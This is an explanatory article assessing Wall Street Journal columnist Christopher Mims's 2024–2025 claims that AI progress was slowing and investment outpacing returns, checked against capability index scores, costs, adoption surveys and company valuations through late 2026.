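# Christopher Mims's skepticism about AI: the criticism and how his claims held up

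## Who Christopher Mims is and what he has argued about AI

Christopher Mims is an American journalist who has written a technology column for The Wall Street Journal since 2014. In columns published in 2024 and 2025, he argued that progress in artificial intelligence was slowing, that spending on it was outpacing returns, and that existing models barely think. He is a reporter rather than an AI researcher, so most of what he wrote about AI is based on interviews, surveys and other people's papers.

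He came to the Journal from Quartz, an online business publication. The Journal's hiring notice, as it appears in the Benton Institute's *Christopher Mims Named New WSJ Tech Columnist*, describes him as Quartz's lead technology reporter and later its technology and science editor. Before that he freelanced for Technology Review, Wired, the Atlantic, Scientific American and many other publications. He has a degree in neuroscience and behavioral biology from Emory University, a field close to the question he took up in 2025 of whether what a language model does should be called thinking. His Journal column is weekly and for some years was called Keywords, according to an archived author page, The Wall Street Journal's *Christopher Mims*. The publisher's biography, Penguin Random House's *Christopher Mims*, lists bidets, brain implants, batteries, venture capital and flying taxis among his subjects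 and identifies him as a co-host of the Journal podcast Bold Names.

In his columns, Mims talks to executives and academics, collects surveys and company figures, and then argues for his own conclusion. He sometimes commits to firm predictions, which makes his claims unusually easy to check. In July 2014, his first year at the paper, he wrote in *The Password Is Finally Dying. Here's Mine* that checks tied to a person's own device would replace passwords, and he printed his Twitter password to prove the point. More than a decade later, people still type passwords.

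### The enthusiasm of early 2024

Mims's later headlines are skeptical of AI, but in early 2024 he was impressed by it. That year he published *I Tried Using AI to Replace Myself*, which the financial blog MishTalk quotes at length in *Are We Entering the AI “Cognitive Revolution”?*. For two weeks he had used AI in every part of his work and home life: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Nomi, along with the AI features in his transcription and note-taking software. The chatbots run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. He wrote that nothing had been so eye-opening since he bought his first smartphone. He said he was "convinced" that a new kind of industrial revolution had begun, one that would automate knowledge work as the first had automated physical labor. Many people were already calling it the "Cognitive Revolution". He estimated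 that there were 100 million knowledge workers in the United States and 900 million elsewhere.

Mims's enthusiasm had limits, which he kept returning to. He found that the best models gave good advice on tasks that people have done and written about online many times, such as swapping an ingredient in a recipe or drawing up a marketing plan for a friend's small business. He also got a logo for an imaginary clothing brand for middle-aged men in about five minutes. But AI, he wrote, nearly always automates single tasks and seldom a whole job. Some jobs, such as customer service, consist mostly of tasks that a machine can do, but even there a person has to coordinate the machines and do the abstract thinking, which he left to humans "for now". He passed on a warning from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu that companies often use automation to cut staff when they could use it to make staff more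 productive, and that inequality could grow as a result.

Mims also built an assistant with a button for suggesting column topics. The first time he pressed it, the suggestions included a topic already on his research list. He called this the most frightening thing the assistant had done.

Several of MishTalk's readers thought Mims was far too credulous about AI. One called the whole thing nonsense and said the AI that Wall Street was selling was decades away. A few months later, Wall Street Journal readers told him he was too skeptical.

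### What he said he had got wrong

On May 16, 2024, after ten years and nearly 500 articles, Mims reviewed his record in *What I Got Wrong in a Decade of Predicting the Future of Tech*. The former IBM executive Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2024) quotes the column at length on his blog, and Kim Bellard's *Getting the Future of Health Care Wrong* applies the column's five lessons to medicine.

Mims began with disruption, the belief that a nimble upstart can beat a bigger, slower competitor. He counted himself among the journalists who had trumpeted it, but he now called it a false idol. He argued that the leaders of big tech companies buy upstarts, or copy and kill them, and that companies in general learn from one another so fast that incumbents can remake themselves at a pace that was once impossible. He thought disruption still happened, but much less often than people in the industry had been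 telling one another.

He next admitted that he had assumed, "again and again", that a technology only has to exist to change how people live. People are creatures of habit and slow to change, so he concluded that they always adopt technology more slowly than one would expect of coldly rational users.

Mims took a rule for deciding whom to believe from Kara Swisher, whose Boomtown column at the Journal was in many ways the forerunner of his. When somebody in tech is hyping a product, Swisher asks how that person is "lying to themselves". Quotes Journal's *Tech is ... full of people lying to themselves* (2024) reproduces the passage, in which Mims adds that this is usually not malicious, because most startups fail and founding one takes a certain amount of magical thinking. According to Bellard, Mims admitted that he had fallen for some people, ideas, gadgets and services himself.

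Mims had also decided that bubbles were useful even when they were wasteful. He cited Bill Gates's 2014 remark that half the startups of the day were silly and most of those would go bankrupt, but that a dozen or so of their ideas would turn out to matter. Mims thought the following ten years had proved Gates right. The last boom left behind Web3 and the metaverse, which he plainly regarded as jokes, but also the mobile internet, automation and AI. An AI bubble means investment in AI, or valuations of AI companies, too high for the returns to justify. When Mims later warns of one, he is not predicting that the technology will come to nothing, since by his account investors can lose a great deal of money on an idea that changes the world anyway.

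In his last lesson, Mims revised a view he had accepted early in his career and credits to the novelist William Gibson, that technology drives all cultural change. He had since seen enough to think that culture shapes technology at least as often, and that people would be foolish not to use their say in how new tools are built and released.

None of the errors that Wladawsky-Berger and Bellard quote is about AI, but in each case Mims had expected too much of a technology or of the people selling it, or had expected it too soon. A columnist correcting for that would naturally look for the next overhyped technology and lower his expectations for it, and in May 2024 the obvious candidate was AI. The correction is sound for adoption, since habits do change slowly. It is much less clear that it helps predict how fast the models will improve, because that depends on data, chips and research much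 more than on office workers' habits.

### "Losing steam"

Fifteen days later, in *The AI Revolution Is Already Losing Steam*, Mims (2024) told readers to expect "significant disappointment", both in what AI could do and in what it would earn for investors. He wrote that the models were improving more slowly and that rivals were converging on similar scores on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks researchers use to compare AI models. AI was also very expensive to build and run, and it was taking a long time to change how most people work. He concluded that spending was probably getting ahead of itself, as it had in the fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s. He closed by granting that the AI of 2024 might well transform "all sorts of jobs and industries" in the long run. He objected to the level of investment, which seemed to assume that AI would improve so much, and spread so quickly, that its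 effect on the economy would be hard to comprehend, when he thought mounting evidence suggested otherwise.

This is less of a reversal than it looks from the headline. In both columns, Mims expected AI to change a great deal of work eventually, but doubted that it would do so by replacing whole jobs. Within a few months, he had changed his view of how quickly this would happen. Still, readers who followed him from "Cognitive Revolution" to "losing steam" in the same half-year could understandably have found the shift abrupt.

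Readers left 691 comments on the column. William Pottle, who had evidently read the look-back, called the new piece "another banger that will be the centerpiece of his next lookback." Michael Goldman predicted that it would not age well because, he said, Mims was considering only general-purpose chatbots. Goldman knew a therapist whose practice saved many hours a week on insurance paperwork with a narrower tool, and a doctor who used another to search the medical literature. Tim McCloskey called the column a "bag job" and asked why it didn't mention AI's potential or quote any developers. The column did mention AI's potential, but only in one sentence near the end of a long piece. Many other readers agreed with Mims. One of them, a professor, said that the column matched what they had been seeing and that students now had to write their papers by hand in class.

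Mims had few named critics outside the comment section, and no exchange between him and any of them on X, Bluesky, Mastodon or Threads is known to survive. The clearest objection came from James Pethokoukis (2024), in *Is the AI Revolution Losing Steam or Just Heating Up?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington. He thought it was too early to say the AI revolution was fading, because some 500 days after the release of ChatGPT, nobody could yet say whether large language models were a step toward human-level AI, or even a technology that would raise productivity much. He objected more to Mims's confidence than to his reasons, and added that anyone building an investment case for AI ought to think hard about every point in the column. Nathaniel Whittemore went through the column section by section in an episode of his podcast, The AI Breakdown, saying where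 he agreed and disagreed.

Wladawsky-Berger was friendlier. He placed the column in a long history of technologies that took decades to deliver benefits, and cited Amara's Law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The law fits Mims's closing concession well, but it is a very lenient standard because it doesn't specify when the short run ends.

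### After 2024

In 2025 Mims turned from the pace of AI to its nature. His April 25 column, *We Now Know How AI ‘Thinks’—and It’s Barely Thinking at All* (Mims, 2025), covered researchers who consider the design of current models fundamentally limiting. His June column on superintelligence, or AI that is smarter than people, drew on a paper from Apple about reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in many steps before they answer. David Labaree, a historian of education, reposted the April column and called its argument compelling. Mind Matters' *Is tech hype starting to get deflated?* praised the June column and remarked that serious pushback against inflated claims for AI was rare in the traditional press.

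Despite his criticism, Mims recommends using AI, and his book *How to AI*, published in January 2026, is a guide to using it at work. Hachette UK's summary of the book describes AI as "merely software" that is great at some things and, at least for now, terrible at others. It promises that workers who experiment with AI will become more productive and more secure in their jobs. Penguin Random House's page for the book includes an endorsement from Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who has written a well-known book on AI's limits and who finds Mims both optimistic and realistic. Other endorsements come from the heads of Salesforce, Box and Docusign, which all sell AI products. A reviewer for the legal research site LLRX credits Mims with "hype-resistance" (*Book Review*, 2026).

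Brady's *How to Ai with Christopher Mims* summarizes an interview about the book in which Mims said that AI supplements human ability more than it replaces it, though it may disrupt entry-level hiring. He also said that companies that ignore the gains will probably lose out to those that don't. Most of this is consistent with his views in early 2024.

### How to check the claims

Mims's own claims in these columns should be judged separately from those of the people he quotes. In the May 31 column, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, said that the models' core abilities had either reached a plateau or at least were improving more slowly. Mims himself said only that improvement was slowing. The gloomy outlook for startups such as OpenAI and Anthropic came from Anshu Sharma, who runs a data-privacy company, and the doubts about productivity came from Peter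 Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School.

Mims is still responsible for the column's thesis, if not for each quotation, because he chose the sources he based it on, and they mostly agreed with each other. Apart from a passing mention of Elon Musk's prediction that human-level AI would arrive the next year, nobody in the column argues that the models would keep improving quickly.

Mims wrote without qualification that the rate of improvement "is slowing", a claim about the present that can be true or false. He hedged other claims, writing that disappointment "may" be on the horizon, that AI "could" become a commodity, and that spending was "probably" getting ahead of itself. His final forecast denies that fast improvement and fast adoption will both happen. If the models improved quickly but workplaces adopted them slowly, he could claim to have been right overall despite being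 badly wrong about the technology, so each part needs to be checked separately.

Mims set no deadlines for his claims, so the dates for judging them have to be chosen by others. The two used here are the end of 2025, which is nineteen months after the "losing steam" column and eight months after the one on thinking, and December 2026. Nineteen months is long enough for any slowdown in the models to show. It will take longer to judge whether companies overspent, because a high share price on either date would only reflect buyers' hopes, and the returns needed to justify it may still be years away.

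## The claim that AI progress was slowing

In the May 2024 column, Mims began his case for a slowdown by arguing that most of the gains in models such as ChatGPT and Gemini came from "shoving ever more data into them". He wrote that this had undeniably worked so far, but that companies had already trained their models on more or less the whole internet, and the world did not contain ten more internets' worth of human writing.

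One way around the shortage is synthetic data, which is generated by AI systems rather than people. Mims relied on Gary Marcus, who said synthetic data had not produced better self-driving cars and that plenty of evidence suggested it would do no better for language models. Marcus also said the models had improved quickly at first but had made only incremental gains in the past fourteen and a half months. Counting back from May 31, 2024 gives mid-March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, so he was in effect saying that nobody had clearly beaten GPT-4 since.

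Mims himself added that the best proprietary models were converging on about the same test scores, and that free ones from Meta and Mistral were catching up. He called this further evidence of a slowdown, but it is weak evidence, because rival models can have similar scores while all of them are improving quickly.

He came back to the subject twice in 2025, more cautiously. In April he wrote that performance might be plateauing, and in June that gains were slower outside coding and mathematics. The June claim is much narrower than his 2024 claim and much easier to defend.

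Most of the column's critics in 2024 focused more on cost and usefulness than on data, but a few readers disputed its premise about data. One pointed out that companies hold vast amounts of business and customer data that never appeared on the internet. Another, James Crawson, wrote that Mims's biggest wrong assumption was that future systems would use "the same architecture of today". Crawson said new architectures had shocking results but didn't name any.

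In his written introduction to *Is the AI Revolution Losing Steam?*, his podcast episode on the column, Whittemore writes that Mims argues AI "is reaching a peak of performance". That is closer to Marcus's claim of a plateau than to anything Mims wrote in his own voice. Whittemore also had a commercial interest in whether AI progress was slowing, since he runs Superintelligent, an AI training business that he advertises alongside the episode.

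### Was progress slow in May 2024?

A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years, because models fail nearly all of it at first and later get nearly all of it right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that took several benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other. But a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, so a faster rise in scores means faster progress. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could finish, as measured by the evaluation group METR.

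By this measure, Mims and Marcus had a good case when the column came out. In the scores Epoch AI published in 2026, GPT-4 has 126.2 for March 2023 and GPT-4o, the best model of May 2024, has 128.8, a gain of less than three points in fourteen months. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and Epoch AI found that no later model had held the lead for much more than three months. The margins of error on these early scores are several points wide, so the true gain may have been larger, or close to nothing, but "incremental" is a fair description.

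By either of two Epoch AI analyses, Mims was right that progress had been slow over the previous year but wrong about the next two years, because it sped up around the time he wrote. The first analysis, from the end of 2025, dated the change to April 2024, the month before his column, with growth of about 8 points a year before that and 15 after. The 2026 analysis fits separate lines to two kinds of model, and gives 6 points a year for ordinary language models and 14 for the reasoning models that OpenAI began releasing in September 2024.

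### Why running short of text did not stop progress

To make a reasoning model, a developer starts with an ordinary language model already trained on human text, then gives it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as solving a mathematics exercise or writing a program that has to pass a test. The model writes out many attempts, and the training makes the steps that led to right answers more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning, needs many problems and a lot of computing power, but very little new human writing.

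The other change is that a developer can get better answers from the finished model by using more computation on each question, because the model works in many steps.

The first such model, o1, did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on PhD-level science questions and high-school competition mathematics. Epoch AI credits the new training method and says OpenAI did not need much more training compute. It is harder to say which part of the method mattered most, because heavier reinforcement learning, longer computation when answering and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026).

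None of this contradicts Mims's premise that unused human text was scarce, but he was wrong to treat more text as the only way to improve models. Marcus's prediction about synthetic data held up less well, since a model's own attempts at a problem are synthetic data. They are useful for training because an external check can separate the good attempts from the bad. Where no such check exists, Marcus's doubts may still be reasonable.

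Crawson's objection also looks better in hindsight, although "architecture" was the wrong word. The systems that came next were still large language models, but developers had changed how they trained and ran them.

### Disappointment in 2024 and 2025

For a time after the column, news reports seemed to support Mims. In November 2024, several news organizations reported that the leading companies' newest and largest training runs had brought smaller gains than the companies had hoped for. The Bloomberg Opinion columnist Parmy Olson (2024) accepted the slowdown as fact and welcomed it. She argued that businesses would have more time to decide how to invest, and that European regulators could make the AI Act more specific without a flood of new models causing unexpected problems.

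Those reports were about the older method of training bigger models on more data, and the index partly supports them. GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, is the last model on Epoch's line for non-reasoning models. It scored 137.6, five points below o1, which had come out two months earlier. But GPT-4.5 scored nearly nine points above GPT-4o, more than three times the gain Marcus had called incremental. So even non-reasoning models had been improving faster since Mims wrote.

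The journalist Garrison Lovely made a forecast much like Mims's at almost the same time. In June 2024 he predicted that the next generation of models, such as GPT-5, would disappoint, and he wrote that improvements since GPT-4 had been no more than marginal. Around the turn of the year, in Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, he quoted that line and said he now thought he had been wrong.

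What changed his mind was mainly the reasoning models, and above all o3, which OpenAI announced on December 20, 2024. On a test of fixing real problems in open-source software, the top score had gone from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. On one of the hardest mathematics benchmarks, it had gone from 2% to 25% in a matter of months. Almost three years had separated GPT-3 from GPT-4, but o3 came about three and a half months after its predecessor. (MIT has since disowned one study that Lovely cited, on materials scientists who used AI. It concerned AI's usefulness in research, and his case about the models doesn't depend on it.)

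Lovely thought so many people missed this because most don't do graduate-level science and had no way of noticing that a chatbot had become much better at it. The day after the o3 announcement, he found headlines in the New York Times, Wired, The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg suggesting that progress was slowing. Lovely's explanation probably helps explain Mims's view too, since Mims judges technology largely by what it does for ordinary workers.

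Lovely's original forecast then came true in one sense, because many users found GPT-5 underwhelming when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Yet its score of 150.0 was almost exactly what Epoch AI's trend line gives for that day, 150.07. OpenAI had released o3, which scored 147.1, to the public only four months earlier, so people who kept up with each new model saw a gain of about three points, while anyone who went straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have seen a gain of 24.

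### The record up to November 2026

The table gives the highest score on the index at several points since GPT-4.

| Release | Model | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

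The best score rose 26 points in the nineteen months from GPT-4o's release to the end of 2025, so Mims's 2024 claim was wrong as a forecast. His April 2025 remark about a plateau was also badly timed. It appeared nine days after the public release of o3, when the best score had risen 18 points in eleven months.

The evidence from 2026 counts even more strongly against a slowdown. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had just changed its scoring method, but this moved the stronger models by only about a point on average. They noted that the score was above the trend for reasoning models and warned that it was "just one data point". The warning is sensible, because the trend line gives about 168 for that week, with a margin up to about 174, so steady growth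 at the existing pace could just about produce such a score. If Epoch's trend line for non-reasoning models had continued, the record in November 2026 would have been around 146, which o3 had already passed in April 2025.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) came to a similar conclusion about the skills that matter for AI research itself. They added that these skills were becoming harder to measure.

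In June 2025, Mims claimed that gains were slower outside coding and mathematics. Epoch AI's April 2026 report found a clear acceleration on three of the four measures it studied, but noted that all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and Epoch warned that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. On the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, progress continued at its earlier pace, neither accelerating nor slowing. WeirdML is an imperfect test of Mims's claim because it also involves writing code, allows only five attempts without outside tools, and has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models.

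There is also evidence on the other side. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described a test on the strategy video game Slay the Spire, in which the leading models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty within six months. A game has a clear winner and loser, though, and the models were weaker on tasks without such a clear outcome. When Epoch gave six of them tasks from its own work, the best did well at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that even the two newest leaders did not meet the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These results show how good the models are and can't establish how fast they are improving, but they match the pattern Mims described.

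A slowdown could still come. In early 2025, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic said they could keep increasing the computing power for reinforcement learning at the current rate for only one or two more years before reaching the limits of their infrastructure. Epoch AI took this to mean that the exceptional growth of 2024 and 2025 might soon slow. Mims likewise argued that progress would suffer because one ingredient was running short. The argument may be right this time, but at the end of 2026, with most of the two years gone, the index shows no sign of a slowdown.

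### Did the models converge?

Mims's observation that scores were converging was accurate and still holds. In May 2024 the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within about two and a half points of one another. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on 169, GPT-6.1 Sol on 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 on 166. Fable 5.2 took a clear lead in November, but GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it by November 17. The leaders are about as close together as they were when Mims wrote, but their scores are about 40 points higher. He could therefore infer very little from their closeness in 2024 about how fast they were improving, though it matters more for prices and profits.

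Models that nearly tie on the overall index can also differ in specific fields. When GPT-6 Astra first took the lead, Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it had set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, score below the tied leaders. The best of them in May 2024, DeepSeek-V2, scored 124.6, about four points behind GPT-4o. By July, Meta's largest Llama model had matched GPT-4o, which is consistent with Mims's remark about Meta catching up. The leaders then moved ahead again, and in June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 was ten points behind Claude Fable 5.

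However, the gap has shrunk when measured in time. DeepSeek-V2 fell short of the score GPT-4 had set fourteen months earlier, while GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind the best closed models. The lag on the cybersecurity version of the index was six to seven months in October 2026. The real gap may be wider, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to do well on benchmarks.

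## The claim that AI cost too much, spread slowly and drew too much investment

Mims thought the converging scores mattered for business as well as research because they suggested that AI could become a commodity, a product whose rival versions are so alike that they compete mainly on price. He argued that once everyone knows how to build a technology, the winner is whoever makes it most cheaply, and he thought electric vehicles had recently reached that stage. By his account, AI was reaching it while the industry still spent far more than it earned and had few customers who depended on its products.

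### What AI costs to run

The column cited a calculation by Sequoia, a venture-capital firm, that the industry had spent $50 billion on Nvidia chips to train AI in 2023 and brought in only $3 billion in revenue. Mims called the difference alarming. The comparison is a little harsh because a chip bought in 2023 can generate revenue for several years, but the $50 billion also leaves out buildings, electricity and staff.

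Mims thought the cost of running the models mattered more in the long term than the cost of training them. A chatbot has to compute each answer from scratch, which takes far more resources than returning a conventional search result. For a popular service, he wrote, running the model costs far more than training it.

One reader, JR Katz, called the column "comical" because personal computers had also been very expensive at first and technology always gets cheaper. *From AI Bubble to AI Superstructures*, a reply written within days, made a similar argument at greater length. It agreed with Mims that models would become commodities but welcomed this because developers could then combine many cheap models into larger systems. It also predicted that Nvidia's forthcoming Blackwell chips, expected to sell for $30,000 to $40,000 each, would cost around $5,000 five years later.

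The critics were right about prices. Estimates available at the end of 2025 differed widely, but all showed a steep fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of a correct answer fell about 3-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 24-fold on another. It also cites an Epoch AI analysis suggesting that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level.

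Suppose a company pays $300,000 for a million AI answers, and the price per answer then falls 24-fold in a year. The same million answers now cost $12,500. But if the company responds to the lower price by running AI over every document it handles, it may need 32 million answers, which would cost $400,000, a third more than its original bill.

Something similar has happened across the industry, and customers have also moved to newer models and given them longer tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. So Katz was right that AI would get cheaper, but Mims was also right that companies would keep paying enormous sums for it.

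It is harder to say when revenue began to cover the costs. IEEE ComSoc's *AI is more than a bubble; it's a data center debt bomb* (November 2025) gave figures suggesting that OpenAI had spent more than $12.4 billion over seven quarters just on running its models in Microsoft's data centers. OpenAI's implied revenue for the same period was at least $6.8 billion. The true figure was probably much higher, because by then OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year. Still, the figures suggest that Mims's worry about running costs remained reasonable at the end of 2025.

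The claim that AI cost too much had weakened by mid-2026, at least for Anthropic. The company expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and its first operating profit, $559 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. That margin of about 5% is thin, but a company with ruinous running costs would not have expected a profit.

### How far AI has spread

Mims based his claim about slow adoption on two surveys. Microsoft and LinkedIn found that three in four white-collar workers used AI at work, while Ramp, which manages companies' expenses, found that about a third of companies paid for at least one AI tool. He inferred a "massive gulf" between workers who were just playing with AI and those who relied on it and paid for it. The surveys can't show this, because one counts workers and the other counts companies, and a single company that pays may have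 thousands of employees using the tool. Adoption was also not slow by Ramp's measure, which had risen from 21% a year earlier.

Pethokoukis had better evidence for the same conclusion. He cited a Goldman Sachs analysis of a Census Bureau survey, which found that under 5% of American firms had adopted generative AI, well below the level needed for large economy-wide productivity gains. Goldman expected AI to add no more than a tenth of a percentage point to US productivity growth until 2027. But while only 12% of the chief information officers it surveyed planned to spend at least 5% of their technology budgets on generative AI in the coming year, half expected to do so within three years. This is partly why Pethokoukis thought it was too early for a verdict.

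Wladawsky-Berger explained the delay with the "productivity J-curve", an idea from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. A company that adopts a major new technology first has to redesign its processes, retrain its staff and invent products that use it. It spends this money up front but gets most of the benefit later, when it "harvests" what it has built. On this view, even a technology that eventually changes everything can be expected to spread slowly and earn poor returns at first. The J-curve supports Mims on timing, but it also means that weak returns in 2024 were poor evidence about returns in 2034.

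The Census survey is the best check on Mims because it ran throughout the period. Conversable Economist's *How much are US firms using AI tools* (2025) reports that the share of businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 5% at the start of 2024 to about 10% in November 2025. Adoption had doubled, but about nine in ten businesses still weren't using AI, so Mims was right at the end of 2025 that it was spreading slowly.

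Several readers of the 2024 column expected AI to pay for itself by replacing staff. Kevin Walmsley reasoned that a robot that replaces a teenager flipping burgers is worth $15 an hour, while one that replaces a radiologist is worth $4,000 a day. He predicted that AI would replace most people in radiology, pharmacy, insurance billing and many other fields within fifteen years. Howard H predicted that companies would aim to cut staff by 70% or more and that Mims would soon regret the column. Mims had relied on Peter Cappelli, who thought AI was unlikely to save companies much on payroll because it could help people do their jobs but couldn't replace them.

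The readers' deadlines are still years away, but large savings had not appeared by mid-2026. That June, Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* cited a Bain survey of 951 large companies in which savings from AI fell well short of projections, though most planned to spend more. Uber used up its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in four months and then capped its employees' use of AI. One of its top executives said the spending was getting "harder to justify". Amazon shut down an internal ranking of AI use after employees ran throwaway tasks to climb it. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the question of whether the spending would show up in revenue "the most fair criticism".

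The journalist Derek Thompson saw this backlash as a normal stage in adopting a technology rather than a sign that AI was doomed. He accepted that the surge in AI revenue would slow if the biggest companies came to see AI agents as a waste of money. Mims had made a similar point in 2024, when he said the cloud business would last only if customers got enough value from AI to keep paying for it.

Mims was broadly right that AI would spread slowly, but wrong to expect this to hold back revenue. In 2026, when most of the economy was "still at the starting line", as Axios put it, Anthropic expected its revenue to more than double in a single quarter because its existing customers were spending heavily.

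### OpenAI, Anthropic and the dim future

Anshu Sharma gave the column's gloomiest forecast. He thought Microsoft and Google could probably attract enough users to make their AI investments worthwhile, but only by spending vast sums over many years. He expected that startups such as OpenAI and Anthropic would be unable to keep up, and that their future could be dim. As evidence, Mims noted that Inflection AI's co-founder had left for Microsoft with other employees and that Stability AI's chief executive had left abruptly.

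Mims added that OpenAI's revenue was too small for its valuation. The Financial Times had put its annual revenue at at least $2 billion, and the company hoped to double that by 2025. Investors valued it at nearly $90 billion, about 45 times its revenue.

By November 2025, OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, five times its own target. In March 2026 it was heading for a valuation of $852 billion after raising $122 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Investors were therefore paying about 43 times the November revenue, nearly the same multiple that Mims had found excessive. The multiple was probably somewhat lower by March, since revenue was still growing. Even so, anyone who had bought in at a valuation of $90 billion would have made a very large profit on paper.

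Anthropic grew faster still. Its annualized revenue rose from $4 billion in July 2025 to more than $9 billion by January 2026, and the company told investors to expect more than $50 billion by the end of July. It was worth $183 billion in late 2025, when Garfinkle (2025) profiled it in *How Anthropic grew*. According to The Next Web, its valuation had passed OpenAI's by the time it filed confidentially to go public in 2026. It went public that November.

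Sharma was therefore wrong about the two companies he named, at least so far. He was right that competing would take enormous amounts of money, but he assumed that startups couldn't raise it. Some of the money they raised came from the big companies he expected to crush them. Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, at a valuation of $380 billion, included part of the $15 billion that Nvidia and Microsoft had promised to invest, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's $380 billion valuation vaults it next to OpenAI, SpaceX* (2026).

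The commoditization argument has held up better than the forecast, because customers care about price. *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (Nusca, 2026) described adoption of the costly Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time, as disappointing. But the leading companies still charge very different prices for different models, and Anthropic could hardly have grown as it did if buyers had considered its products interchangeable with free ones.

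### Is it a bubble?

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable for internet traffic that took years to arrive. Many of their investors lost everything, while later companies built huge businesses on the cheap capacity left behind. Mims thought AI spending was probably running ahead of demand in the same way.

Some investors who responded to the column were sympathetic. In VC Cafe's *Is the GenAI revolution hype waning?* (2024), Eze Vidra of the venture firm Remagine Ventures thought that AI would last but that the hype had probably peaked for now. He cited a 76% fall in seed investments in generative AI in the first quarter of 2024. *From AI Bubble to AI Superstructures* urged readers to cheer the bubble on. It argued, as Mims had in his look-back two weeks before the column, that a boom can ruin its first investors and still leave something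 valuable behind.

Spending then rose far beyond its 2024 level. In his November 14, 2025 column, *When AI Hype Meets AI Reality*, Mims tried to work out how much revenue would justify it. *Investors Face Reality That Most Required AI Infrastructure Cannot Be Built* (Low, 2025) reproduces the column. Analysts at JPMorgan expected the world to invest $5 trillion in AI infrastructure through 2030. They calculated that AI products would have to bring in an extra $650 billion a year, indefinitely, to give investors a 10% annual return. That is more than one and a half times Apple's revenue, or about $35 a month from every iPhone owner in the world.

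If anything, the target looks too low. A 10% return on $5 trillion is $500 billion, which leaves only $150 billion a year for electricity, staff and replacement chips. OpenAI's annual revenue rate in late 2025 and the rate Anthropic expected for July 2026 add up to about $70 billion, roughly a ninth of the target. That total excludes what Google, Microsoft and others earn from AI, and investors don't need revenue to reach the target until the $5 trillion has been spent. The industry could get there if it grew as fast as Anthropic recently has, but it would fall far short at the growth rate of an ordinary software company.

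High revenue alone doesn't show whether AI is a bubble, because that depends on what investors paid and how much profit they eventually get. Fortune (2026) estimated that if Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, it would need annual profits of $59 billion to $79 billion to be priced like the average large technology company. The operating profit Anthropic expected for the second quarter of 2026 would come to about $2.2 billion over a full year, before interest and taxes. Anyone buying at that valuation would be betting that profits will grow around thirtyfold, which is possible for a company growing this quickly but far from assured.

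Some of the revenue also comes from inside the industry. INET's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* describes how Nvidia invests in OpenAI, which plans to buy millions of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also owns about 5% of CoreWeave, a data-center company that buys its chips. CoreWeave's biggest customer is Microsoft, which also invests in OpenAI. These deals can make sense for each company, but they make demand look stronger than it is if the money ultimately comes from investors rather than from people who use AI.

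Whether AI drew too much investment depends on whether outside customers pay enough, over the working life of the chips and data centers, to cover the full cost and a reasonable return. This is harder to achieve with chips than it was with fiber, because cable stays useful for decades while chips lose value quickly. If a $35,000 chip really is worth $5,000 after five years, its owner has to earn the money back fast.

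AI companies have had too little capacity, which is the most important difference from the fiber boom. In his November 2025 column, Mims reported that customers had already booked nearly all of GE Vernova's output of turbines and other power equipment through 2028, and that a shortage of transformers was holding back construction. A year later, Epoch AI still found that demand for AI chips exceeded supply. There is no sign yet of the unused capacity that ruined the fiber companies, but the shortage doesn't prove that demand will last, since many of the buyers are spending investors' money.

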